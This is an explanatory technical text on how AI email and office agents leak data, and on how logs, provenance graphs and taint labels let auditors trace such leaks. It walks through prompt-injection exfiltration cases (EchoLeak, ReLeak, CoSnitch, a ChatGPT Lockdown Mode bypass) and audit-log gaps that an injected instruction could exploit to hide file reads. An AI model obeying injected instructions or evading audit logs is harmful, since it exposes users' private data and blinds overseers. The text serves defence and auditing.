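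A log that stops when the assistant gives its final answer would not record this transmission. It might show that the assistant created a file, which would give the auditor a reason to check it for outside links. Proof that the data left would have to come from the service that processed the file.

Messages can also leak data after the agent has finished. In May, Willison (2026) discussed a flaw in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. The messages could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could send data to an attacker, even though the user was already entitled to the information.

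This case shows why checking only the named recipient is not enough. If the assistant emails Dana the reserve price, the check passes because she is on the list of allowed readers. But the same email could contain an image that sends the price to someone else when she opens it. The check also has to cover everyone else who will receive data when the message is opened.

The Cowork flaw could also expose OneDrive links that let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. An attacker could obtain a long document by extracting one short link, so the amount of text in an outgoing request is a poor guide to how much information it discloses. The agent's record might show which link leaked, but the auditor would need OneDrive's download record to tell whether anyone used it.

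### Sandboxes with a way out

Assistants often write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Antipov reports that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the sandbox for these programs has no incoming or outgoing network traffic. In the remaining ReLeak attack, the researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft first scored the flaw 7.4 and later raised the score to 8.6. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code tool, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected these agents.

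Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) reports a path from ChatGPT's isolated code environment to the public internet. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through this path, which could also give an attacker remote control of the environment.

A vendor's description of a sandbox is weak evidence that no data left it. An auditor should ask for the program the agent ran and a record of network traffic collected outside the sandbox. Monitoring software inside the sandbox could miss traffic, and an attacker who controls the sandbox might be able to alter the software's records.

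Check Point also found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) traces the flaw to a feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT. The preview ran in a sandbox, but a page could open a window that lacked the same restrictions. An attacker could deliver such a page through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a malicious customised version of ChatGPT. *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* (Loupia, 2026) specifies that the attack needed no click in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application.

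The preview feature allowed the outside communication that Lockdown Mode is meant to block. Such a restriction has to cover the application's windows, previews and images as well as the agent's tools. The application on the user's computer sent the request, so that computer's network record would probably be better evidence than a list of the model's tool calls.

A week earlier, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. The victim had to open a shared chat and click once, after which the attacker's code could act within the victim's signed-in session and, The Hacker News reports, make requests on the victim's behalf. If someone did this to Dana, the server's log might attribute the attacker's requests to her.

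### Demonstrations and known victims

All of these were demonstrations by security researchers. The table gives each main flaw's number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, if it has one.

| Flaw | CVE number | What the victim had to do | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Ask Copilot a question | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Click a link | By June 2026 |
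| CoSnitch | CVE-2026-24301 | Click a link | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak: code | CVE-2026-78501 | Ask Copilot a question | 17 September 2026 |
| Lockdown Mode flaw | — | No click in ChatGPT Classic | 18 September 2026 |
| ReLeak: files | CVE-2026-124132 | Ask Copilot a question | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: images | CVE-2026-124115 | Ask Copilot a question | 15 November 2026 |

The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the EchoLeak attack the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. The product was in commercial use, but the theft was a test, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Varonis had seen no evidence that attackers had used CoSnitch, and Antipov reports that Cato knew of no ReLeak victims when it published. Varonis' account of SearchLeak describes what an attacker could do and does not identify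 anyone who lost data. The Hacker News likewise describes the Lockdown Mode flaw as something an attacker could exploit.

These statements are not equally strong, because knowing of no victims is different from having established that there were none. Reports can confuse the two. Faisal's introduction says Microsoft stated that no customers were affected by ReLeak, but the article itself says only that Cato knows of none. The difference matters most when an attack produces little unusual activity. Varonis says CoSnitch gives no anomalous signals, so their absence is little evidence that nobody used it. Microsoft is better placed to check for attacks that passed through its own services, provided it kept the relevant records.

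The flaws also remained open for months after their discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim contacted Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed its patch in May, about four months later. CoSnitch took about eight months, from December 2025 to August 2026, and the ReLeak image flaw took 12 to 16 weeks. Ravia says that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft repaired CoSnitch on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, and did the same for ReLeak. Customers therefore had nothing to install, but they still need records from before the repairs to find out whether data left in that time.

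AI may be making such flaws easier to find. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. Varonis found part of CoSnitch by asking Copilot about itself. Copilot's explanation of why an attack would not work included an undocumented setting that made the attack possible. Attackers could use the same methods, though neither case shows that they have.

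### How much the model's resistance helps

For an injected email to cause a leak, the assistant has to retrieve it, the model has to obey it, and a channel has to be open. The probability of a leak from one email is therefore

P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, if retrieved) × P(channel open, if obeyed).

Tests of a model's resistance to injection measure the middle term. In Anthropic's July 2026 test, the upper limit on this term for the newer Claude models was about 0.4%. At that rate, 100 independent attempts that all reached the model would have about a 33% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33). The real rate could be far lower, and repeated attempts on one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

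Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop any of the three attacks in ReLeak, but this does not give a success rate, because the researchers could keep adjusting their attempts until something worked. A product can therefore resist nearly all the injections in a fixed test and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. The result also applies to Copilot as a whole, including its filters and the way it retrieves mail, so it is weak evidence of how another product using the same model would perform.

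Fixing a channel changes only the last term of the formula, and only for that channel. The fix protects the user even when the model follows an injected instruction, so limiting outside communication is worthwhile despite the failures in Lockdown Mode. An agent that is allowed to send email can still leak data that way, even if its model resists injections and the image viewer is patched.

### Leaks without an attacker

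Agents usually overshare through a channel the task already uses. If Dana's assistant misjudges what Marco is allowed to know, it will most likely disclose the price in the email she asked it to send, and a complete log of tool calls will contain that email.

An attacker has a reason to choose a less visible route. Because E3 was in the context, the auditor should also check the images and links in the assistant's replies, the pages it opened, the files it saved and any code it ran, and should keep checking for disclosures after the conversation ends. The assistant can also disclose data through these routes by mistake. If it searches the web for "Harbour reserve price 480,000" to check the figure, it discloses the price to the search company even if it never tells Marco.

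## Logs and provenance: the record an audit relies on

Suppose a week later Priya finds out that Marco knows the reserve price, and Dana's employer asks an auditor whether the assistant told him. Nobody watched the run, so the auditor has to rely on what software recorded at the time. The run involved several systems, and each kept a different record.

### Four records of the same run

- The transcript is the text the model received and generated, including Dana's request, the three emails, the model's tool requests and its reply.
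- The tool-call log is the application's list of the calls it ran, ideally with the values it passed to each tool and the results.
- The audit log of the application that holds the data, here the mail service, lists which messages an account opened or sent.
- The network log lists connections to other computers. An operating-system log adds the programs that ran and the files they opened.

The table applies when the transcript and tool-call log keep full text and the mail service logs message numbers and addresses but no contents.

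| Outcome | Transcript | Tool-call log | Mail service's audit log | Network log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted price | The figure in E2 and in the email | The same | E2 opened, a message sent to Marco | A connection to the mail service |
| Paraphrased price | The figure in E2 and the paraphrase in the email | The same | E2 opened, a message sent to Marco | A connection to the mail service |
| Diverted summary | The instruction in E3 and the outside address | The same | The outside address | A connection to the mail service |
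| Telling meeting | The price and the proposal, but no proof that one led to the other | The same | An ordinary message to Marco | A connection to the mail service |

The assistant reaches the mail service over an encrypted connection, so the network log looks the same whatever the assistant sends. The log is more useful when data leaves without a tool call, as in the image attacks on Copilot.

The mail service probably also keeps the message itself in Dana's sent folder. That copy is good evidence of what Marco received, since it doesn't depend on the agent's logging, but anyone with access to the mailbox can delete it.

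A tool-call log is less informative when the tool is a web browser that the agent operates by clicking and typing. The log may show that the agent typed a figure and pressed a button, but not what the button did. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a system that confines browser agents by applying rules to HTTP messages, the requests and responses that browsers and websites exchange. These messages show the effect of whatever the agent clicks in a form that a rule can refer to. They would also help an auditor, because they show which site received the figure and in which field.

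### What an entry should contain

A useful entry for the assistant's email to Marco would have these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:02:07 |
| User | Dana |
| Agent | The assistant, with its version and the model it used |
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | Marco's address, the subject and the full body |
| Result, or its hash | "Sent", with the mail service's message number |
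| Origin of the data | The mailbox search that returned E1, E2 and E3 |
| Policy decision | Allowed, under the rule "one email, to Marco" |

The log has to record each policy decision when it is made, because the rules may change before the audit. Without that record, the auditor cannot tell whether a rule permitted an email or no rule covered it.

A hash is a short, fixed-length code that software computes from data of any length. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can in practice find two different texts that give the same code. If the log holds only a hash of E2, an auditor who later gets E2 from Priya can compute its hash and compare it with the logged one to confirm that the assistant read exactly that text.

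Hashes conceal long texts better than short values. Anyone who suspects that a logged hash stands for a price in whole thousands below one million can hash all 999 possibilities and look for a match, unless the system used a secret key to compute the hash. An auditor also cannot search a hash for a phrase such as "just under half a million", so the log must contain the full text of anything the agent sent, or a reference to a stored copy.

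Microsoft's audit log for Copilot has many of these fields. An entry records the user, the time, the agent's version and the model. It also lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels and any policy that blocked access, and flags items in which Microsoft's software detected an injection. For Dana's run, it could list all three emails and flag E3. The absence of a flag would be weak evidence that an item contained no injection, since the ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's injection defences.

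The entry identifies the prompt and the response only by number. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft deliberately limited this log to metadata, which leaves out the text of the exchange. The auditor would have to find Copilot's answer elsewhere, for example in the compliance records that Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) notes that some of these records encode the exchange, so a search for 480,000 would find nothing in them until the auditor decoded them.

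### Completeness, integrity and attribution

A log is complete if it has an entry for every event it is supposed to cover. It has integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries since the system wrote them. Its attribution is correct if each entry identifies who or what caused the event.

It is hard to attribute an agent's actions because the assistant acts through Dana's account, possibly on a stranger's instruction. A log entry that names only Dana is misleading about what happened, even though it identifies the correct account. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, from the security-training company Pistachio, explains that Microsoft records a file read through Copilot as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user. This describes the event more accurately, but an auditor who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss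 everything the assistant read.

A hash chain protects integrity. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here *H* is a cryptographic hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Three entries from Dana's run would give:

- *h*₁ = *H*(*h*₀, "searched mailbox, returned E1, E2, E3")
- *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, "sent email to Marco, body includes 480,000")
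- *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, "replied to Dana")

Suppose someone later deletes the figure from the second entry. When the auditor recomputes *h*₂, it no longer matches the stored value, and neither does *h*₃, which depends on it. Removing the second entry or reordering the entries also breaks the chain.

A person who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recomputing *h*₂ and *h*₃ and storing the new values. The auditor therefore needs a copy of *h*₃ that this person could not alter, such as one the system sent to another organisation soon after the run. The auditor can also use this copy to check whether someone has removed the last entry, which would otherwise leave a valid chain of two entries.

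A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the system never recorded. If the application also sent the summary to the outside address but wrote no entry for it, all three hashes would still match. They would also match if an entry was false when the system wrote it.

An auditor has to check a log's completeness against something outside the log. The auditor can compare two independent records, for example by looking for messages that the mail service sent on the assistant's behalf but that are missing from the tool-call log. The auditor can also perform a known action and check whether an entry appears.

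### Building a provenance graph

Provenance is the recorded history of where a piece of data came from and what it was made from. A provenance graph represents this history as a network. Its nodes are data items and actions, with an arrow from an item to each action that used it and from an action to each item it produced. Software can build the graph by going through the log in order:

1. The search entry gives arrows from E1, E2 and E3 to the search, and from the search to the model's context.
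2. The next model step gives an arrow from the context to that step, and another from the step to the text of the email.
3. The send entry gives arrows from the text to the send action, and from there to the message in Marco's mailbox.

An auditor who follows the arrows back from Marco's mailbox reaches all three emails. This works only if the entries share identifiers, so that software can match a request to its result and a send action to the mail service's record.

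Databases can make such links exact, because each operation in a query has a defined effect on each row. Summers and colleagues describe a notation called provenance polynomials, in which multiplication stands for a join and addition for alternative ways of reaching the same row. If a result row has the provenance *a*₁ × *b*₁ + *a*₁ × *b*₂, the database produced it by joining row *a*₁ with row *b*₁ and with row *b*₂ and then merging the results, and no other row contributed.

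Capturing full provenance can slow a query by orders of magnitude. FlowGuard instead rewrites each query to check a provenance rule as it runs. In early tests by the researchers who built it, this usually added almost no time, because FlowGuard never captures the full history. It is therefore a good way to prevent a forbidden flow, but it leaves less of a record for a later investigation.

The researchers consider it unclear how to extend exact provenance to agents and tool calls. A language model has no equivalent of a join, and anything in its context may have affected what it generated. The graph of Dana's run therefore connects the email to E2 even if the summary contains nothing from E2. NeuroTaint, which reconstructs an agent's data flows after a run, also uses a provenance graph.

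This kind of graph is better at ruling sources out. If the log is complete and E2 never entered the context, the price in the email did not come from E2 in that run. The assistant might still have remembered the price from an earlier session, but the graph can show this only if the stored memory recorded where the price came from.

Distinctive values help narrow the possible sources. If the outside address appears in E3 and nowhere else in the context, the assistant almost certainly took it from E3. A date that appears in all three emails cannot be traced this way.

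The origin of an instruction matters as well as the origin of the data. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise an issue in a software project, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. The agent has changed its task because of text it read, as it would under a prompt injection, but here the change is useful. They distinguish useful changes from injections by where the text came from and how far the task changed, and add that the source of an instruction is hard to assess. An agent's instructions can come from any text it reads, whereas a web page usually loads its scripts from explicit addresses.

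### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

The assistant's answer when an auditor asks why it included the price is more text from the same model, as is the reasoning it wrote during the run. When a model explains an earlier choice, it generates a plausible account from the context and has no separate record of which words influenced that choice. An injection can also specify what reason the model should give.

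Reasoning written before the action is somewhat better evidence, because the model had it in its context when it acted. If the assistant wrote "E3 asks me to send this to the outside address" and then did so, the auditor has a good lead. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence, because Dong and colleagues' tests included leaks that the model never mentioned. The log should keep the model's reasoning as a record of what the model wrote, not of where the data came from.

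### Gaps in deployed products

In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot gave the summary, but the audit log did not show that it had read the file. Korman found this gap by accident while triggering log entries to test a product, and he concluded that it could occur by chance.

Accounts of what was missing differ slightly. Korman writes that the log was empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros describes an event without the file's name. An event without the file's name would show when Dana used Copilot, but not that Copilot had read a document containing the reserve price.

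The gap depended on whether the answer linked to the file, so Copilot may have built the log entry from the references in its answer instead of recording each read as it happened. If so, an attacker's injected instruction could have kept the file out of the log, just as Korman's request did.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman it would complete a fix on 17 August. It issued no CVE number, and Korman reports that it had no plans to tell customers. Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

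After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. This was only one test. The fix also does not fill in old entries, so an organisation investigating a leak from before 18 August 2025 cannot treat a missing entry as evidence that Copilot did not read a file.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a gap in the log of settings for the custom agents that companies build with Copilot Studio. The researchers created a test agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with Microsoft's documentation. Four documented events were missing:

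- changes to how users sign in to the agent
- changes to App Insights, which can log the agent's conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Someone with editing rights could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off conversation logging, published the new version and then extracted data anonymously. Copilot's usual interaction entry would also have been missing, because it requires a signed-in user. Datadog describes this as a possible attack and reports no victims. Sign-in records for Copilot Studio would have remained, so an investigator could have identified who had the opportunity to make the changes, but not what they changed.

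Microsoft restored all four events by October 2025, but the events for sign-in settings and App Insights were missing again in a November retest. Datadog Security Labs still could not produce them consistently when it published its findings in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. An organisation that relies on such log entries therefore has to repeat the test from time to time.

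A log of changes to settings matters most when a bad setting caused the leak, because only that log could show who added the project mailing list to Dana's mail tool, and when.

### Logging standards and providers' logs

OpenTelemetry is an open project that develops common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields of a "span", the record of one operation by an AI system, such as a tool call. It recommends recording the tool's name and, where available, an identifier for the call. Recording the call's arguments and result is optional, and by default software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs.

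With those defaults, the log of Dana's run would show a mailbox search followed by an email. The entries would be the same for a correct summary, a quoted price or a diverted summary, because the log would omit the tool calls' arguments, including the recipient's address. The format also has no tool-call fields for the origin of the data or the policy decision, so an organisation that wants to record these has to add its own.

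The format is still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August it was still marked as in development and had no official release.

Model providers offer business customers compliance logs, whose coverage varies by product. Anthropic's Compliance API gives Claude Enterprise customers the prompts, responses and tool-call content of sessions in its agents Cowork and Claude Code. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that adding these sessions closes a gap. *Compliance API 常见问题* says the API captures sessions on a user's computer if the user has signed in with an Enterprise account. If Dana had used a personal account, her employer would probably have no transcript.

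Dana's employer might instead have built the assistant itself on the Claude Platform, where developers' software calls the model directly. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* states that the log there covers logins and changes to settings, but not exchanges with the model. Logging also starts only when the customer turns it on. The employer's own application would therefore need to be recording the transcript and tool calls before anything went wrong.

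OpenAI distinguishes a log of events from a query about an account's current state. It describes the log as append-only, meaning that entries can be added but not changed. If Dana deletes a conversation, a query may no longer return it, but an earlier event would remain in the log. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) says that customers can export these events as immutable files within minutes. A customer that stores a hash of each file on arrival can later check that its copy has not changed, without having to trust either company's staff.

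### Legal duties

Article 12 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It does not mention tool arguments, recipients or the origin of data.

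The duty does not yet apply. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

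An email assistant such as Dana's probably does not count as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably does, but its log could satisfy the wording of Article 12 without showing who received an applicant's medical history.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If Dana had approved the email before it went out, an auditor would want to know whether the approval screen showed her the full text or only Marco's name.

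### The log as a store of private data

A full transcript of Dana's run contains the reserve price, so storing it in a log that every system administrator can read would disclose the price to them. The auditor also needs permission to read E2, Priya's email, or a way to check the relevant part without seeing the rest.

A thorough log makes leaks easier to find, but it also increases what the organisation may have to hand over in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents could demand every file the logs show Copilot opened, even briefly during a search.

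A log that stores the full context at every step can grow quickly, because the model receives the whole conversation again each time. If each of *n* steps adds *m* words, this log holds *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 words, while a log that stores only the new words holds *m* × *n*. For a run of 50 steps, the full log is 25.5 times as large and contains no extra information, provided the application never shortened or edited the context.

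OpenTelemetry recommends that organisations handling sensitive data or large volumes keep the content in a separate store and put only references in the main log. Many people can then see that the assistant sent Marco an email at 14:02, while only a few can open the text. Deleting the content after a fixed time reduces the risk further but limits how far back an audit can go. Microsoft keeps its logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. CoSnitch went unfixed for about eight months, so a log with that limit would have lost the earliest weeks by the time it was fixed.

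Another approach is to keep private values out of the transcript. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android that replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the agent sees them. Each placeholder gives only an identifier and the type of data, such as a payment card. The operating system keeps the real value in a protected store, inserts it where a task requires it, and records the path from source to sink. An auditor could follow a card number through the run without reading it. The method works best for data with a recognisable form or a label from the app's developer. A reserve price in the middle of Priya's email has neither, so the system might leave it in plain text in both the agent's context and the log.

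## Taint tracking: labels that follow the data

An auditor can use a provenance graph after the run to find that E2 was among the sources of the email to Marco. While the agent is still running, taint tracking works out the part of this history that matters for permissions. Software attaches a label, or taint, to each item that enters the agent and computes a label for everything the agent makes from it. A confidentiality label specifies who may read the data, and an integrity label indicates whether its origin is trusted.

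### Labels and the join

The rules come from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model has a set of labels, a relation that defines where data with each label may flow, and an operator that gives the label for data combined from several sources.

When labels are lists of readers, data may move to a new label only if that label adds no readers. Dana can copy the schedule, which she and Marco may read, into a note that only she may read, but she cannot copy a private note into the schedule. In symbols, {Dana, Marco} ⊑ {Dana}, where ⊑ means "is no stricter than". Some pairs of labels, such as E1's {Dana, Marco} and E2's {Dana, Priya}, have no order because each includes a reader whom the other excludes.

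A text made from both emails therefore needs a third label. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as each of them. For lists of readers, Costa and colleagues use the intersection:

{Dana, Marco} ⊔ {Dana, Priya} = {Dana, Marco} ∩ {Dana, Priya} = {Dana}

Only Dana may read a summary of E1 and E2, so the assistant may not send it to Marco. It may not send it to Priya either, even though she wrote E2, because the summary might contain part of the schedule. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a nearly identical example with sales figures, and adds a variation. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be in both lists, and the assistant could send him the summary.

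For integrity, the join is "untrusted" if any input is untrusted. Suppose Dana's company trusts mail from colleagues, who include Priya and the sender of E1, but not mail from outside:

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Dana, Marco | Trusted |
| E2 | Dana, Priya | Trusted |
| E3 | Dana, the outsider | Untrusted |
| Summary of E1 and E2 | Dana | Trusted |
| Summary of all three | Dana | Untrusted |

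Denning argues that a result's label must be at least as strict as the label on each input, because otherwise a program could remove the label from a number by adding zero to it. Denning also argues that making the label any stricter than the inputs require would achieve nothing, because a program that may copy two items separately to the same place can combine them there.

Joining labels adds no restrictions beyond those already on the inputs, so taint tracking misses inferences from combined facts, such as working out the reserve price from the deposit.

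### Tracking in ordinary programs

In an ordinary program, software can apply the join one operation at a time. Suppose a script takes the price from E2 and a date from E1:

1. It divides the price by ten to get the deposit, 48,000. The result keeps the price's label, {Dana, Priya}.
2. It puts the date and the deposit into one line of text. The line gets the join, {Dana}.
3. It copies the date alone into a reminder. The reminder keeps the date's label, {Dana, Marco}, and may go to Marco.

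The tracker labels the deposit, which a search for 480,000 would miss, because the deposit was calculated from the price. It does not label the reminder, which was written without using the price.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) showed that taint tracking could work on a phone. Its modified version of Android marks data from sources such as the location sensor, the address book and the phone's identification number. It stores 32 bits next to each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data. Copying a value copies its bits, and combining two values gives the result every bit set in either one. Each message between apps and each file on disk gets a single set of bits. When marked data reaches the network, TaintDroid logs the kind of data, the app and the destination.

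The researchers used 30 popular apps by hand for about 100 minutes, and TaintDroid flagged 105 network connections. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate, such as requests for maps, and classed the other 68, from 20 apps, as potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Four of these apps sent it in a binary format, which a search for coordinates written as text would have missed. The researchers repeated the test in 2012 on the apps that still existed and found that a similar proportion used data suspiciously, according to a longer version of the paper (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014).

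Tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14% on the original system and by up to 32% on a later version of Android. Ordinary apps showed almost no delay.

TaintDroid has two weaknesses that also matter for agents. It follows only explicit flows, so an app can avoid detection by basing its actions on private data without copying the data. Its labels can also spread too far. For example, a phone's subscriber number includes country and network codes that Android uses constantly as settings. TaintDroid put one label on the whole number and on each message that contained part of it, so the label spread to large amounts of unrelated data. The researchers had to stop labelling the number for their experiment.

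### What a language model changes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has no separate operation that puts the price into the email. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026), a project at Columbia University, starts from the fact that any input token can influence any output token. Costa and colleagues therefore give the output the join of the labels of everything in the context, a rule that is safe without further analysis.

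This rule handles paraphrase well. "Just under half a million" gets the same label as 480,000, because the label depends on what the model read, not on what it wrote. A proposal to meet also gets the label if the model wrote it after reading the figure, but if the model decides to send nothing, there is no text to label.

Like the provenance graph, the rule is better at excluding sources than at confirming them. The label {Dana} on an email to Marco means only that the email may contain information he is not allowed to read. If the label includes Marco, the email contains nothing copied or reworded from a message he is not allowed to read, provided that the source labels were correct and the tracker missed no input.

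### Label creep over five steps

Suppose the assistant opens the three emails one at a time. Costa and colleagues treat the developer's and user's instructions as trusted and public by default, so the context starts with the least strict label.

| Step | What the assistant does | Who may read what it writes next | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives Dana's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| 2 | Opens E1 | Dana, Marco | Trusted |
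| 3 | Opens E2 | Dana | Trusted |
| 4 | Opens E3 | Dana | Untrusted |
| 5 | Writes to Marco | Dana | Untrusted |

After step 2, the assistant can still write to Marco. By step 5, it can no longer send him even the words "summary to follow". It also can't answer Priya or search the web, because all three emails stay in the context and the label never becomes less strict. This build-up of restrictions is called label creep. In the original run, a single search returned all three emails, so the context had its final label before the assistant wrote anything.

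Older systems had the same difficulty. Denning describes ADEPT, a 1960s time-sharing system that gave each running program a label equal to the join of the labels of every file it had opened, and never relaxed that label. Dana can clear the assistant's label by starting a new conversation, but the assistant then loses everything it has read.

### Labels on single fields

One remedy is to label each part of a tool's result separately. A mail tool, for example, could label each message's sender, subject and body. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, accepts a label on any field. Microsoft has added such labels to messages in the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools.

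Separate labels help only if the strictly labelled fields stay out of the context. Before the model sees a field, FIDES checks whether it would make the context's label stricter. If so, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The assistant can still pass the variable to a tool, for example to forward the text of E2 to Priya without reading it.

A summary is harder, because the assistant has to read what it summarises. At the start of Dana's task, FIDES would hide the text of all three emails, since the context has no restrictions yet. The assistant would have to open E1, which limits the readers to Dana and Marco, and leave E2 closed. The assistant could then send Marco the summary, but it would omit everything in E2, including any harmless news alongside the price.

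The assistant also has to identify which email it can safely open. Microsoft lists label-aware agents as future work. Its label tracking in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, is experimental, keeps one label for the whole context, and does not yet cover every tool.

Strict rules can block legitimate tasks even when labels are finer. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes a complete plan before it reads any data, which lets software track the label of each value through the plan. Turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, and from 62.5% to 35.3% on a version with several requests in a row. Most of the loss came from integrity checks, which block actions that depend on outside data labelled "untrusted". Many legitimate tasks require such actions, for example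 paying the amount on a supplier's invoice, so the checks block them even when the label is correct.

### Keeping only the influential labels

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to drop the labels of inputs that the model did not need. For Dana's summary, their method would work like this:

1. The model writes a summary from the full context. Its label is {Dana}.
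2. The software picks a less strict label, {Dana, Marco}, and sets aside every email with a label that does not permit this. Only E1 remains.
3. It measures how likely the model would have been to write the same summary from E1 alone. If the summary is almost as likely as before, the software treats the other emails as unnecessary.
4. The model writes a new summary from E1 alone. The system discards the first summary and returns the new one with the label {Dana, Marco}.

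Step 3 uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. If the model gives the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

The less strict label passes if removing the emails raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ, which the researchers set to 0.2 in their agent tests.

Suppose every token has a probability of 0.8 in the full context, which gives a perplexity of 1.25. Without E2, the probability of each of the two tokens that state the price falls to 0.001. In a 50-token summary, perplexity rises to about 1.63, and the label stays {Dana}. In a 200-token summary, it rises only to about 1.34, so the test passes even though the price came from E2.

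This mistake does not reveal the price to Marco, because the model writes the final summary without E2. The same is true if an injected instruction misleads the test. Leaving out E2 protects only the summary's content, since E2 can still affect whether Marco receives a summary.

The method loses some of the answer's content and needs extra calls to the model. In the worst case, when the labels have no order, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the system from ever relaxing the label, which makes the agent less useful but leaves the data protected.

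The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Of 40 short agent conversations, 20 allowed a less strict label. The method relaxed the label in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, compared with 9 and 16 for simply asking the model which documents it had used. On questions about pairs of news articles, the method found the less strict label in only 57% of the possible cases with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. The agent conversations involved at most two retrieved documents each, so the news results are probably a better guide to a mailbox full of long, overlapping messages.

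Siddiqui and colleagues also point out a simpler option. When the application knows the recipient in advance, it can retrieve only what that person may read. Dana named Marco in her request, so the mail tool could have searched only messages he was allowed to read, and E2 would never have entered the context. This does not work when the agent has to read the mail to find out whom to write to.

Another approach is to estimate influence and record the estimate. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1 and spreads the label only where one item's content causally contributes to another. If the text is not rewritten, however, underestimating an influence removes a label that should have stayed. The scores are therefore safer for guiding an investigation than for deciding that an email can be sent.

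### Tracking in the operating system

AOHP, the modified Android that replaces private values with placeholders, builds on TaintDroid. The model never receives the private values, so they don't taint its whole context. When the agent needs to use a value, it sends the placeholder to a trusted program, which can format, compare or combine the real values. If the result is still sensitive, the program returns another placeholder. The program uses ordinary operations, so the system can carry labels through them and check the labels before data is displayed, stored or sent.

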